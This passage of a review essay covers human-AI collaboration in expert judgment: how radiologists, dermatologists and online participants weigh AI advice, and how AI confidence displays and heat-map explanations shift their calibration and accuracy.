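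Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, argued that people's confidence tracks how widely others share their answer. An expert can therefore feel as sure of a common mistake as of a right answer, and an AI that makes the same mistake would add to confidence that was already too high.

### How radiologists combined the AI's reading with their own

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper revised in November 2025, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested how well experts make these adjustments. In their experiment, which supplied Martin's data, 227 radiologists estimated the probability that various abnormalities were present on chest X-rays. For some patients, they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The reference answers were the average judgments of five experienced chest radiologists.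 The main results concern two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its output shrank the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but on average their probabilities came no closer to the reference answers. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought their probabilities 4% closer to the reference answers.

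To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues used a model of how people update their beliefs. The model works with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. In the example above, the expert's odds of being right are 7 to 3 and the AI's are 4 to 1. If their errors are independent, agreement multiplies her odds by 4, giving 28 to 3, or 90.3%. Disagreement divides them by 4, giving 7 to 12, or 36.8%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the model adds a weight for each source of evidence:

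log-odds with AI = b · (evidence from the AI) + d · (log-odds without AI)

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the ratio of its output's probability if the disease is present to its probability if the disease is absent. An ideal reasoner gives both sources full weight, so b and d are both 1. She also calculates these probabilities given what she has already seen, so that information she shares with the AI counts only once.

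Agarwal and colleagues define two departures from this ideal. In automation neglect, a person gives the AI's evidence less weight than her own (b < d). In signal dependence neglect, she treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own, even though both come partly from the same X-ray.

The researchers could estimate the weights only from the 68 of 227 radiologists who had read the same patients' cases both with and without the AI. Of these, 33 did the two readings in separate sessions at least two weeks apart, and 35 read each case first without the AI and then with it. The radiologists gave their own evidence a weight (d) of 0.87 but gave the AI's evidence a weight (b) of only 0.26.

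These weights come from the version of the model in which radiologists ignore the overlap. That version fitted the data far better than two versions in which they take it into account. Its J-statistic, which is lower when the data depart less from what the model implies, was 1.62, compared with 29.38 and 28.39 for the others.

Applying the estimated weights to the 1,000-question example shows how the two errors interact. (The calculation leaves out the model's constant term.)

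| The expert's confidence in her original answer | AI agrees | AI disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct level with overlapping errors | 84% | 31% |
| If she ignores the overlap but gives full weight to both sources | 90% | 37% |
| If she ignores the overlap and uses the radiologists' weights | 75% | 59% |

When the AI agrees with the expert, ignoring the overlap would make her too confident, but giving the AI little weight more than offsets this and leaves her 9 points underconfident. When the AI disagrees, both errors make her too sure of her original answer, by a total of 28 points. She would keep her answer every time, since her confidence in it never drops below 50%. Her mean confidence would be 71% and her accuracy 70%, so she would look almost perfectly calibrated overall.

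Ignoring the overlap can also move a radiologist's belief in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality and the AI gives one patient a 30% probability of having it. On its own, that output is a reason to be more suspicious. But if the radiologist has already seen a suspicious shadow, an output of only 30% from the same image may be a reason to be less suspicious. In the experiment, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own probability estimates, whereas an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

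The researchers grouped the radiologists' assessments by the direction and size of the change the model predicted for someone who ignores the overlap. They then measured how AI advice affected the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the radiologists' probabilities and the reference answers.

| Predicted change if the radiologist ignores the overlap | Share of assessments | Change in distance from the reference answer |
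|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 24.7% | −0.111 (better) |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 53.8% | +0.033 (worse) |
| Wrong direction | 21.5% | +0.043 (worse) |

The gains and losses almost exactly cancel when weighted by their shares, which fits the lack of improvement on average. Underweighting the AI could not have caused the losses by itself. Someone whose only error is giving the AI too little weight still moves in the right direction, but not far enough, so any change in her decisions is an improvement.

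AI advice also did harm when radiologists had been confident that an abnormality was absent. A radiologist who raises her estimate of the probability of disease from 10% to 30% after seeing the AI's advice still answers "no", but her confidence in that answer drops from 90% to 70%. If the patient is healthy, the advice has made her less sure of a correct answer.

The researchers did not include the updating model in the plan they registered before the experiment, and they leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI worked. The reference answers are expert opinions, although the main effects remained when the researchers constructed those answers in several other ways. The result also matters outside radiology, because people who combine AI-assisted labels with the AI's own output can similarly count the AI's evidence twice.

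### Agreement reassures more than disagreement unsettles

In many expert tasks, agreement with the AI is a matter of degree. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 20 radiologists, three of them still in training, looked for lung nodules (small growths that may be cancerous) on seven CT scans. For each scan, they reported the nodules they found, estimated the probability of cancer, recommended a follow-up, and rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's findings and could revise their answers and ratings. The study produced 140 assessments.

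| Judgment | Answer changed | Confidence rose | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nodules | 27 | 75 | 7 |
| Probability of cancer | 32 | 42 | 8 |
| Follow-up advice | 12 | 22 | 6 |

Confidence in the nodules rose in 75 assessments, but the radiologist and the AI had found exactly the same nodules in only 26, so at least 49 of the rises followed some disagreement. In at least 22 of those 49, the radiologist didn't change the number of nodules she reported.

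This may be reasonable. The AI marked at least one false nodule on four of the seven scans, so a radiologist could dismiss a false mark and still feel reassured that the AI had found the same main nodule as she had. Ewals and colleagues suggest that the AI gave radiologists a sense of safety by acting as an extra check, whether or not they agreed with its output. If so, their confidence rose partly because the AI had checked the scan, and depended less than it should have on what the AI found.

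The researchers compared accuracy with and without the AI only for the follow-up advice. Two expert radiologists had agreed on the correct advice for each scan. The participants did slightly better with the AI, giving correct advice in 100 assessments compared with 94 without it. In at least 10 of the 22 assessments where confidence rose, the advice stayed the same, and the mammography residents also sometimes changed only their confidence. On three of the seven scans, most radiologists still gave the wrong advice after seeing the AI's findings. The article does not report confidence separately for right and wrong advice, so it is unclear whether these radiologists became surer of their mistakes. All seven patients had cancer, and no comparison group took a second look without the AI.

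A survey suggests why disagreement might have so little effect. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely and had access to an AI that flags bleeding inside the skull. While 50.8% said they trusted the AI when it agreed with their interpretation, only 3.1% said they did when it conflicted with their first impression.

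These answers concern trust in the AI, not confidence in a diagnosis, but they suggest a risk. A radiologist who counts the AI's agreement as support but dismisses its disagreement will become surer in some cases and less sure in none, so her average confidence will rise even if she never changes a diagnosis.

The radiologists may have had good reasons for trusting their own judgment over the tool's. Only 18.5% of them found the tool's rate of false alarms acceptable. An expert who is much more accurate than the AI should usually keep her answer when they disagree, but she should become less sure of it. Suppose she is right on 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the AI on 800, with independent errors. They disagree on 230 questions, and she is right on 190 of those. Her confidence should therefore fall from 95% to 83% when they disagree and rise only to 99% when they agree.

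Some radiologists seem to lose confidence when the AI disagrees, even if they don't trust it. In the same survey, 30.8% said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions. A survey cannot show whether they doubted themselves too much or in the wrong cases.

Advice from other people can have similar effects. In *Interaction with others increases decision confidence* (Heath and Gonzalez, 1995), participants predicted sports results or considered dilemmas about how much risk to take. They discussed the decision with others, then made the final choice alone. Discussion made them more confident in both kinds of task. In the sports studies, it did not make their predictions more accurate, improve their calibration or make their confidence a better guide to which predictions were right. Even when everyone they consulted disagreed with them, participants often kept their choice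 and were no less confident in it.

Heath and Gonzalez argue that people use discussion more to build a case for what they already think than to collect information. In their third study, participants became more confident after building a case for their position alone. An expert who sees an AI disagree with her may also start listing reasons why she is right. This could explain why contrary advice sometimes leaves confidence intact or raises it, although Heath and Gonzalez did not study AI advice.

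People also give too little weight to advice from other people. In four studies reported by Minson (2011), people who made numerical estimates in pairs underweighted their partner's estimates, especially when these were far from their own, and feedback about accuracy didn't correct this. People yielded more to their partner and became more accurate when they asked about the basis for their partner's estimate than when they explained their own. The radiologists may therefore have given the AI's evidence too little weight out of a general habit of favouring their own judgment, rather than a particular distrust of machines.

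Confidence gained from agreement may also make people less open to later advice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes an experiment in which pairs would have made significantly more accurate estimates if they had yielded more to outside input. If agreement with an AI has the same effect, an expert whom the AI has just supported might give less weight to a colleague's objection.

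### Knowing one's own limits

To use advice well, people need to know how likely they are to be right without it. Someone who is right 60% of the time but believes she is right 90% of the time will reject advice from an AI that is right 80% of the time, though she would accept it if she knew her own accuracy.

Caplin and colleagues tested this idea in their photograph experiment, published in *Management Science* in 2026. Each of the 732 people they recruited online judged 160 photographs by stating the probability that the person pictured was over 21. The researchers randomly assigned 493 participants to see an AI's probability on half of the photographs, while the other 239 never saw one. Everyone judged the other half alone, and the researchers used those judgments to measure each person's unaided accuracy and calibration. Their main measure of calibration was the absolute value of a person's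 net confidence.

Working alone, 79.5% of participants were overconfident, and mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 points, from 65.5%. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.35 points more. Among people with equal calibration, those whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 2.16 points less. People with low ability who knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. Still, 68% of the participants with access to the AI would have done better by always copying it.

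For the average participant, the AI's advice raised accuracy by 14 points on photographs the AI got right and lowered it by 17 points on those it got wrong. For each standard deviation increase in net confidence, participants gained 2.52 points less from correct advice. They also seemed to lose 1.93 points less from wrong advice, but that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This is what one would expect if overconfident people override the AI too often and underconfident people defer to it too readily.

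The researchers could not randomly assign calibration as they did access to the AI, so the extra 1.35 points is an association. Well-calibrated people may differ from others in ways that also help them use advice. However, the estimate barely changed when the researchers accounted for scores on a reasoning test, and calibration did not predict accuracy among people who never saw the AI. They also estimated that if everyone were perfectly calibrated, the accuracy gap between stronger and weaker performers using the AI would shrink from 3.9 points to 2.3. That estimate holds only if improving people's calibration would change how they use advice.

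Martin, a co-author of that experiment, looked for the same pattern among the 227 radiologists. His analysis covered 15 findings, compared with two in Agarwal and colleagues' main analysis. AI assistance raised the radiologists' accuracy by only 0.52 percentage points on average, from 90.09% to 90.61%. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 0.685 points less from the AI (p = .005). Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.493 points more (p = .026), a difference nearly as large as the average gain.

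When Martin left accuracy out of the analysis, calibration did not predict who benefited (estimate = −0.009, p = .960). More accurate radiologists in this sample also tended to be better calibrated, and their accuracy left them less room to improve, which probably hid any advantage from their calibration.

The result for calibration is also sensitive to the choice of data and measure.

| Analysis (holding accuracy equal) | Extra benefit per standard deviation of calibration, in points | p |
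|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, all 227 radiologists | 0.493 | .026 |
| 159 who read different patients with and without AI | 0.481 | .174 |
| 33 who read the same patients in separate sessions | 0.153 | .302 |
| These two groups together | 0.393 | .132 |
| 35 who always read with AI second | 0.812 | .009 |
| 140 on a list supplied with Yu and colleagues' analysis code | 0.337 | .246 |
| Each radiologist given equal weight | 0.501 | .054 |
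| Readings without clinical history | 0.636 | .063 |
| Readings with clinical history | 0.263 | .239 |
| Expected calibration error as the measure | 0.363 | .238 |

When net confidence kept its sign, more confident radiologists benefited less, by 0.343 points, but this result was also not significant (p = .121). Some versions not in the table gave significant results, including two that used different reference answers. In every estimate that holds accuracy equal, better-calibrated or less confident radiologists benefited more. However, the largest estimate comes from the group that always read with the AI second, so their improvement may partly reflect a second look at the X-ray.

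Martin did not preregister the analysis, and he describes the results as associations, not as effects of changing a radiologist's accuracy or calibration. The results fit the pattern in the larger experiment with photographs but are too fragile to establish that the pattern holds among experts.

Calibration can improve with practice, at least among beginners. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely white blood cells were to be of a type that can indicate cancer. One group practised with an AI that displayed cautious probabilities, and the group's expected calibration error fell by 0.046 on a later test. Because participants took that test without the AI, the experiment does not show whether better calibration would have helped them decide when to follow an AI's advice.

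## How the AI's stated confidence pulls on the expert's

Many AI systems display a confidence figure next to their answer, for example "malignant, 80%". The figure can help an expert decide how much to rely on that answer, but it can also change how sure she is of her own answers, even those she gives before seeing the AI's output. If an AI usually displays about 80%, her own confidence ratings may drift toward 80% without her accuracy improving.

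*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which people who worked together became more alike in their confidence, whether or not they were equally good at the task. The paper's own experiment tested whether working with an AI has the same effect.

### Predicting incomes with an AI

Li and colleagues recruited 270 adults in the United States through an online platform. Participants read eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and years of education, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered on a slider that also recorded their confidence, from 51% to 100%. Each participant judged 40 people alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right in 32 of the 40 cases (80%), and its average confidence was nearly the same, at 80.4%. Without its help, participants were right 63.9% of the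 time.

The researchers randomly assigned the AI one of three roles:

- **Adviser:** participants saw the AI's prediction and confidence after their own first answer, then gave a final answer.
- **Peer:** the prediction with the higher confidence, the participant's or the AI's, became the joint decision.
- **Decision-maker:** the AI's prediction always stood, and participants only watched.

Half the participants in each role also learned after every question whether the answers were right.

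In all three roles, participants rated their confidence in their own answer before they saw the AI's output for that question, so only the AI's confidence figures from earlier questions could affect the rating. Li and colleagues measured how far each participant's mean confidence in each block of 40 was from the AI's 80.4%. The table shows how much that distance shrank compared with the first block, in standard deviations.

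| | Working with the AI | Alone again afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All 270 participants | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 135 without feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 135 with feedback | 0.32 | 0.18 (not significant) |

Participants' confidence moved toward the AI's. The shift partly faded once the AI was gone, but their confidence stayed closer to the AI's than it had been at first. Their accuracy did not change significantly across the three blocks. The shift was probably only a few percentage points, because among participants with the AI as adviser, the distance between their confidence and the AI's had a standard deviation of 5.2 points in the second block.

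Feedback weakened the AI's influence on participants' confidence, probably because it showed them that they were right less often than they might expect from the AI's figures. The AI's role made no detectable difference. Even participants who only watched the AI decide shifted their confidence toward the AI's.

Participants who had the AI as an adviser also rated their confidence in their final answers. These ratings were on average 3.0 points from the AI's, compared with 7.9 points for first answers. Most of that closeness was justified. Participants' first answers matched the AI's on about 69% of questions. Given how often each was right, a shared answer would be right about 82% of the time, and when they disagreed, the AI would be right about 76% of the time. Someone who followed the AI therefore had good reason to be roughly 80% sure. The drift in confidence in first answers had no such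 justification, because those answers had not become more accurate.

The experiment leaves some doubt about whether the AI's figures caused the drift. Every participant worked with the same AI, and no group answered all 120 questions alone. Most participants started out less confident than the AI, so anything that made them surer, such as practice or the reassurance of having an AI at hand, would also have brought their confidence closer to the AI's. Li and colleagues point out that some participants who started out more confident than the AI became less confident. However, people whose confidence is unusually high on one occasion tend to be closer to the average on the next, so some of them would have become less confident anyway.

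Koch cites the experiment as showing that people who had worked with a high-confidence AI remained more confident in themselves afterwards, and calls this transfer of confidence a robust mechanism. That claim is too strong, because the experiment had no low-confidence AI for comparison. In the study of novices judging blood cells, practice with a cautious AI improved later calibration, which offers some separate support for the idea that an AI's stated confidence can have a lasting effect.

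### Why calibration got worse for most and better for some

Drifting toward the AI's confidence can improve or worsen a person's calibration, depending on how confident and accurate she was beforehand. Suppose an AI displays an average confidence of 80%, and three people each move halfway toward that figure while their accuracy stays the same.

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Net confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
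| Slightly overconfident | 64% | 70% → 75% | +6 → +11 points |
| Very overconfident | 64% | 90% → 85% | +26 → +21 points |
| Underconfident | 72% | 60% → 70% | −12 → −2 points |

The first person's calibration gets worse because she was already overconfident, and moving toward the AI's higher figure raises her confidence further. The second person's calibration improves because the AI's figure is lower than hers. The third person's also improves, but if she moved all the way to the AI's 80%, she would become 8 points overconfident.

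In the second block, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI. Among them, those whose confidence was closer to the AI's had a higher expected calibration error (*r* = −0.80 between distance and error, holding accuracy equal). Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, and those closer to the AI had a lower error (*r* = 0.99). The remaining 44 were underconfident, and those closer to the AI also tended to have a lower error, though the relationship was weaker (*r* = 0.31).

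These correlations follow largely from arithmetic. If a person's confidence lies between her accuracy and 80%, being closer to 80% means being further from her accuracy. The correlations show how the drift would affect calibration, but they are not separate evidence that the AI caused the drift.

Participants' confidence also became less informative about who was good at the task. In the first block, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (*r* = 0.17). In the second and third blocks, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. Average confidence would therefore have been little help in choosing the best forecasters in the first block, and almost no help by the third.

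### Changed beliefs or changed numbers

When a person's confidence rating rises from 70% to 75%, she may believe she is more likely to be right. Or she may feel as sure as before but report a higher number because the AI has shown her which numbers are normal for the task. Li and colleagues think participants imitated the AI, deliberately or not, which is compatible with either explanation.

One of their results may reflect a change in belief. When the AI was an adviser, participants with worse calibration more often stuck to a wrong answer after seeing the right one from the AI (*r* = 0.34), and their final answers were less accurate (*r* = −0.22). The researchers attribute this to participants relying more on themselves after their confidence had drifted upward. If so, an AI that displays high confidence could make people less willing to take its advice. But the correlations compare different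 people, so they could also have arisen without any drift if some participants had always been too sure of themselves.

The effect of feedback doesn't settle the question either, because a person who learns that she is right on only 64% of questions could correct her belief about her ability or could just learn which numbers to report.

People may also adjust their ratings for strategic reasons. When the AI was a peer, a participant could get her own answer chosen by reporting higher confidence than the AI's. PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* describes an experiment in which people instead reported less confidence when they thought their partner was a machine. The researchers suggested that they may have done this to give the machine's decisions more weight.

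Several tests could help tell a changed belief from a changed use of the scale:

- **Bets.** A researcher could offer the participant a choice between a prize if her answer is right and the same prize with a known chance of, say, 72%. If her rating has risen from 70% to 75% but she still prefers the 72% gamble, her belief has probably not changed as much as her rating.
- **Checks that cost something.** If she really is surer, she should pay for a second opinion less often. If she has only changed her numbers, she should pay for one as often as before.
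- **A different format.** If the AI expresses its confidence in words while she answers in percentages, she has no number to copy. A pull that disappears under these conditions was probably about the scale.

In the experiment that PsyPost describes, participants' pupils tended to widen faster before answers they later reported more confidence in. If an AI raised their confidence ratings without changing this pupil response, that would suggest they were using the rating scale differently rather than feeling more confident. This evidence would be indirect, because pupils also respond to arousal and attention.

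The AUC could not distinguish between the two explanations, because adding 5 points to every rating does not change it, whether those points reflect belief or habit.

If an expert has only changed how she uses the scale, whoever uses her ratings can correct them afterwards. But if she really is surer, she may also skip checks, and correcting her ratings later won't make up for that.

### When the AI's own confidence is wrong

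An AI's confidence can be too high or too low overall, or it can fail to separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers have tested both problems, mostly by measuring people's decisions rather than their confidence.

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and Lee (2024) asked 252 people to say whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each participant's AI was right 70% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. The researchers told half the participants at the outset whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and showed them which answers were right during ten practice questions. The other half got no help in judging the AI's confidence.

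| AI's average confidence | No help: switched to the AI when they disagreed | No help: gain in accuracy | With help: switched to the AI when they disagreed | With help: gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 44.9% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57.0% | 11.9 points | 58.8% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 46.1% | 8.0 points |

Without help, people followed the AI more often when it displayed more confidence, but they gained most from the well-calibrated version. Only about a quarter of those with the overconfident AI noticed that its confidence was too high. With help, about three quarters noticed, yet they still gained less than people with the well-calibrated AI. They now trusted the overconfident AI's predictions less and switched to them less often, although those predictions were as accurate as before. A warning about an AI's confidence can therefore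 cost it trust that its answers deserve. (The paper also reports rates of following wrong advice and rejecting right advice, but under its own definitions these do not fit with the switching rates.)

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, varied how well the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Their 110 participants watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and chose the most common of four colours. They rated their confidence, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their answer and rating. They were shown the correct answer after each of the 100 trials, so they could learn how far to trust the AI's confidence.

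To see why this separation matters, suppose a person is right on a fixed share *h* of cases. She should follow the AI when its confidence is high enough that it is more likely to be right than she is, and otherwise keep her own answer. Her final accuracy is then

final accuracy = h · P(AI's confidence is below the threshold) + P(AI is right and its confidence is above the threshold)

Suppose an AI is right on 66 of 100 cases, a person is right on 53, and their errors are independent. If the AI's confidence is high on all 66 of its right answers and low on all 34 of its wrong ones, she can follow it on the 66 and judge the other 34 herself. She would get about 18 of those right, for a total of 84. If the AI's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, she can do no better than always follow it and get 66.

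The experiment's results were close to what Li and Steyvers' full version of this formula predicts for an ideal user who is as accurate unaided as the participants were.

| AI's accuracy | AUC of AI's confidence | Participants alone | Participants with AI | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
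| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

With the AI's accuracy held at 66%, participants' final accuracy rose from 67% to 78% as the AI's confidence became a better guide to its errors. The AI in the last row was slightly less accurate than the participants it advised, but it still raised their accuracy by 21 points. These participants did significantly better than those advised by the more accurate AIs with an AUC of 0.89 or lower.

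Li and Steyvers analysed participants' answers but not how their confidence changed. Still, their result suggests that an AI's pull on a person's final confidence would be useful when the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If someone adopts the confidence figures of an AI with an AUC of 0.99, her own confidence will become a good guide to which of the AI's answers to recheck, but with an AUC of 0.50 it will be no better than chance.

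In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match the quality of its advice. They gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated AI, which was right on ten and labelled its confidence as high, medium or low. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 points when the AI showed high confidence in right advice or low confidence in wrong advice, but by only 2 points when confidence and quality were mismatched. Participants tended to accept wrong advice given with high confidence and reject right advice given with low confidence.

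Fregosi and colleagues describe the matched advice as well calibrated, but their test is closer to a test of discrimination, because a well-calibrated AI is still sometimes wrong when its confidence is high. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same advice, so differences between the puzzles could account for part of the 18-point gap.

### The missing test on professionals

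None of the participants in these experiments took part as experts, and no published study appears to have repeated Li and colleagues' income experiment with clinicians or other professionals. The AI's stated confidence might influence experts less because they have years of experience with similar cases. But it might still influence them, because many rarely find out whether a particular judgment was right, and participants' confidence shifted most when they received no feedback.

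The closest study of clinicians is *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025). Twenty-eight professionals, about 60% of them radiologists, judged breast ultrasound images with an AI that was right 81% of the time. When the AI displayed less than 90% confidence, they trusted and agreed with its suggestions less, and took longer, than when it displayed no confidence figure. The study did not measure their confidence in their own diagnoses. The figure may not have caused all of these differences, because participants always saw the AI's advice without a figure before they saw it with one, and images on which the AI is unsure are probably harder.

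Rezaeian and colleagues also report that high displayed confidence reduced diagnostic accuracy, and attribute this to over-reliance. That result is doubtful because they estimate a significant drop of 1.5 points when the AI's confidence was high, but a larger, non-significant drop of 8.7 points when it was low. This odd combination may come from a reporting error.

Dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* rated their own confidence only slightly higher when the AI displayed high certainty than when it displayed low certainty (7.82 against 7.69). The radiologists whose data Martin analysed saw the AI's probability of disease, which combines its answer and its confidence in one number. The experiment did not vary the two separately, so it cannot show how much each affected the radiologists.

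A direct test would give professionals the same cases and the same AI answers but randomly vary the confidence displayed with the answers. The professionals would rate their confidence in their own answers before, during and after working with the AI, and a comparison group would judge all the cases without AI.

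## Visual explanations: heat maps, marked features and similar images

An AI that reads medical images can explain its answer visually, for example with a heat map of the regions that most influenced the answer. Developers usually hope the explanation will help doctors notice when the AI has relied on the wrong part of the image. But it may also make doctors more confident in their own diagnoses, whether or not the AI is right.

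### What the expert sees and how it is made

A **heat map** is a layer of colour over the image, often running from blue for regions with little influence on the diagnosis to red for regions with a lot. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, builds one from the network's internal maps, each of which shows where a learned pattern appears in the image. It weights each map by how strongly the pattern affects the score for the diagnosis, then adds the maps together.

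In one common network design, the result is simply the AI's score spread out over the image, as Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out. Suppose fₖ(p) is the strength of pattern k at position p, wₖ is that pattern's weight, P is the number of positions and b is a constant. Then

heat at position p = Σₖ wₖ · fₖ(p)

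score = b + (1/P) Σₚ (heat at position p)

The AI's score is the average value of the heat map plus a constant, so the map adds no evidence about the diagnosis beyond the score. A doctor who treats the AI's answer and its heat map as two separate reasons to agree counts the same evidence twice.

**Marked features** also tell the doctor what the AI detected. To build the system in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Tirtha Chanda and colleagues had 14 dermatologists label 3,611 images of melanomas and harmless moles. The dermatologists chose features, such as black dots at the edge of the lesion, from a fixed list and outlined where each appeared. The system learned to detect these features, and it diagnoses melanoma when it finds at least two that indicate melanoma. The doctor sees each feature's name, an outline around the region that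 most influenced its detection, and a note on whether the evidence is strong. The researchers used outlines because the dermatologists they consulted complained that heat maps hid the lesion.

**Similar images** are examples with known diagnoses. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024), the doctor sees the AI's diagnosis next to four X-rays for which physicians have confirmed the same diagnosis. The system picks these X-rays by their diagnosis, not by how closely they resemble the patient's. They show what the disease looks like but not why the AI diagnosed it, and the doctor has to compare them with the patient's X-ray.

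### Why a highlighted region can feel like confirmation

A highlight shows which area of an image influenced the AI's output, but not which feature in that area did. Suppose an AI classifies a lesion as a melanoma and highlights its lower left part. The dermatologist finds a suspicious pattern there and assumes that the AI responded to it, but the AI may have responded to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same area.

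Chanda's team call this the interpretability gap and warn that it invites confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The highlight also leads the dermatologist to look for signs of melanoma in the area the AI marked, and she may pay less attention to regions that suggest a harmless mole.

Naming the feature narrows the gap, because she can check whether the black dots are there. But the researchers trained their system to choose the features and regions that dermatologists choose, so its explanations will tend to look familiar. The features it named overlapped with participants' choices by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as two participants' choices overlapped (0.28). When a participant and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, participants tended to trust the AI more when the overlap was greater (correlation 0.23), but when both diagnosed a mole,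 the correlation was slightly negative (−0.10).

### The melanoma study

The team tested the system on 116 clinicians: 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and a nurse who specialized in skin cancer screening. Each clinician judged 14 different lesions, half of them melanomas, and saw one lesion twice. Biopsies provided the reference answers.

The study had three phases. In the first, from July to October 2022, the clinicians diagnosed the lesions alone, marked the features that supported each diagnosis, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. In November they diagnosed the same lesions with access to the AI's diagnoses, and in December with access to its explanations as well. At least two weeks passed between phases, and the researchers didn't tell the clinicians that the lesions were the same.

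Balanced accuracy was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis and 73.2% with explanations. The first rise was statistically significant but the second was not (p = .34).

| | AI's diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Mean confidence in own diagnosis (1–10) | 7.52 | 7.78 |
| Mean trust in the AI's decision (1–10) | 6.72 | 6.95 |
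| Agreement with the AI | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The researchers report that confidence was 12.25% higher with explanations than with the AI's diagnosis alone. However, the means in the table, calculated from their averages for lesions on which the AI was certain and uncertain, differ by only 0.26 points, a rise of 3.5%, or about 3% of the scale's range. The larger figure is probably an average of the percentage changes on individual images, which exaggerates increases from low ratings. If one rating rises from 4 to 8 and another falls from 8 to 4, the average change is +25%, although mean confidence is unchanged. The reported 17.52% rise in trust is also only about 3.5% when calculated from the means.

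The clinicians were slightly more confident when the AI displayed high certainty (7.82 against 7.69), but about half of that gap already existed in the previous phase, when they couldn't see how certain it was (7.54 against 7.47). Displaying the AI's certainty may therefore have widened the gap by only 0.06 points.

Even the small rise in confidence may not have come from the explanations. Every clinician went through the phases in the same order, so when they saw the explanations, they were always looking at the lesion for the third time and the AI's diagnosis for the second. Familiarity could account for some of the rise, as in the studies where AI advice always came second. The explanations also combined outlines with text, so the study doesn't show the effect of either alone, though another dermatology trial has compared heat maps with written explanations.

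The same group later found higher accuracy with explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024) tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 lesions. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations added (p = .013). The newer AI was more accurate than the earlier one, and it showed only its most confident explanation instead of all of them. The dermatologists didn't rate their confidence, and they again always diagnosed with explanations after diagnosing without them.

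The eye movements suggest that the dermatologists checked less when they agreed with the AI. With explanations, their eyes paused on the screen an average of 16.7 times per image when they agreed and 22.7 times when they disagreed. Dermatologists may therefore examine an explanation less closely when they have made the same mistake as the AI than when they already doubt it. However, the lesions they disagreed on may have been harder to diagnose, which could also explain why they looked longer.

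### Little effect on confidence in X-ray studies

Two experiments by Susanne Gaube and colleagues measured confidence in the diagnosis and opinions of the advice. The first, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), gave 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency physicians eight chest X-rays each, with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from a radiologist. The advice was wrong in two of each participant's eight cases.

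This experiment shows how doctors respond to wrong advice without visual explanations. Radiologists and other physicians were both about 40 percentage points less accurate when the advice was wrong. Each doctor had two cases with wrong advice, and 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both. Both groups were still significantly more confident in their right diagnoses than in their wrong ones, so low confidence gave some indication that a diagnosis was wrong.

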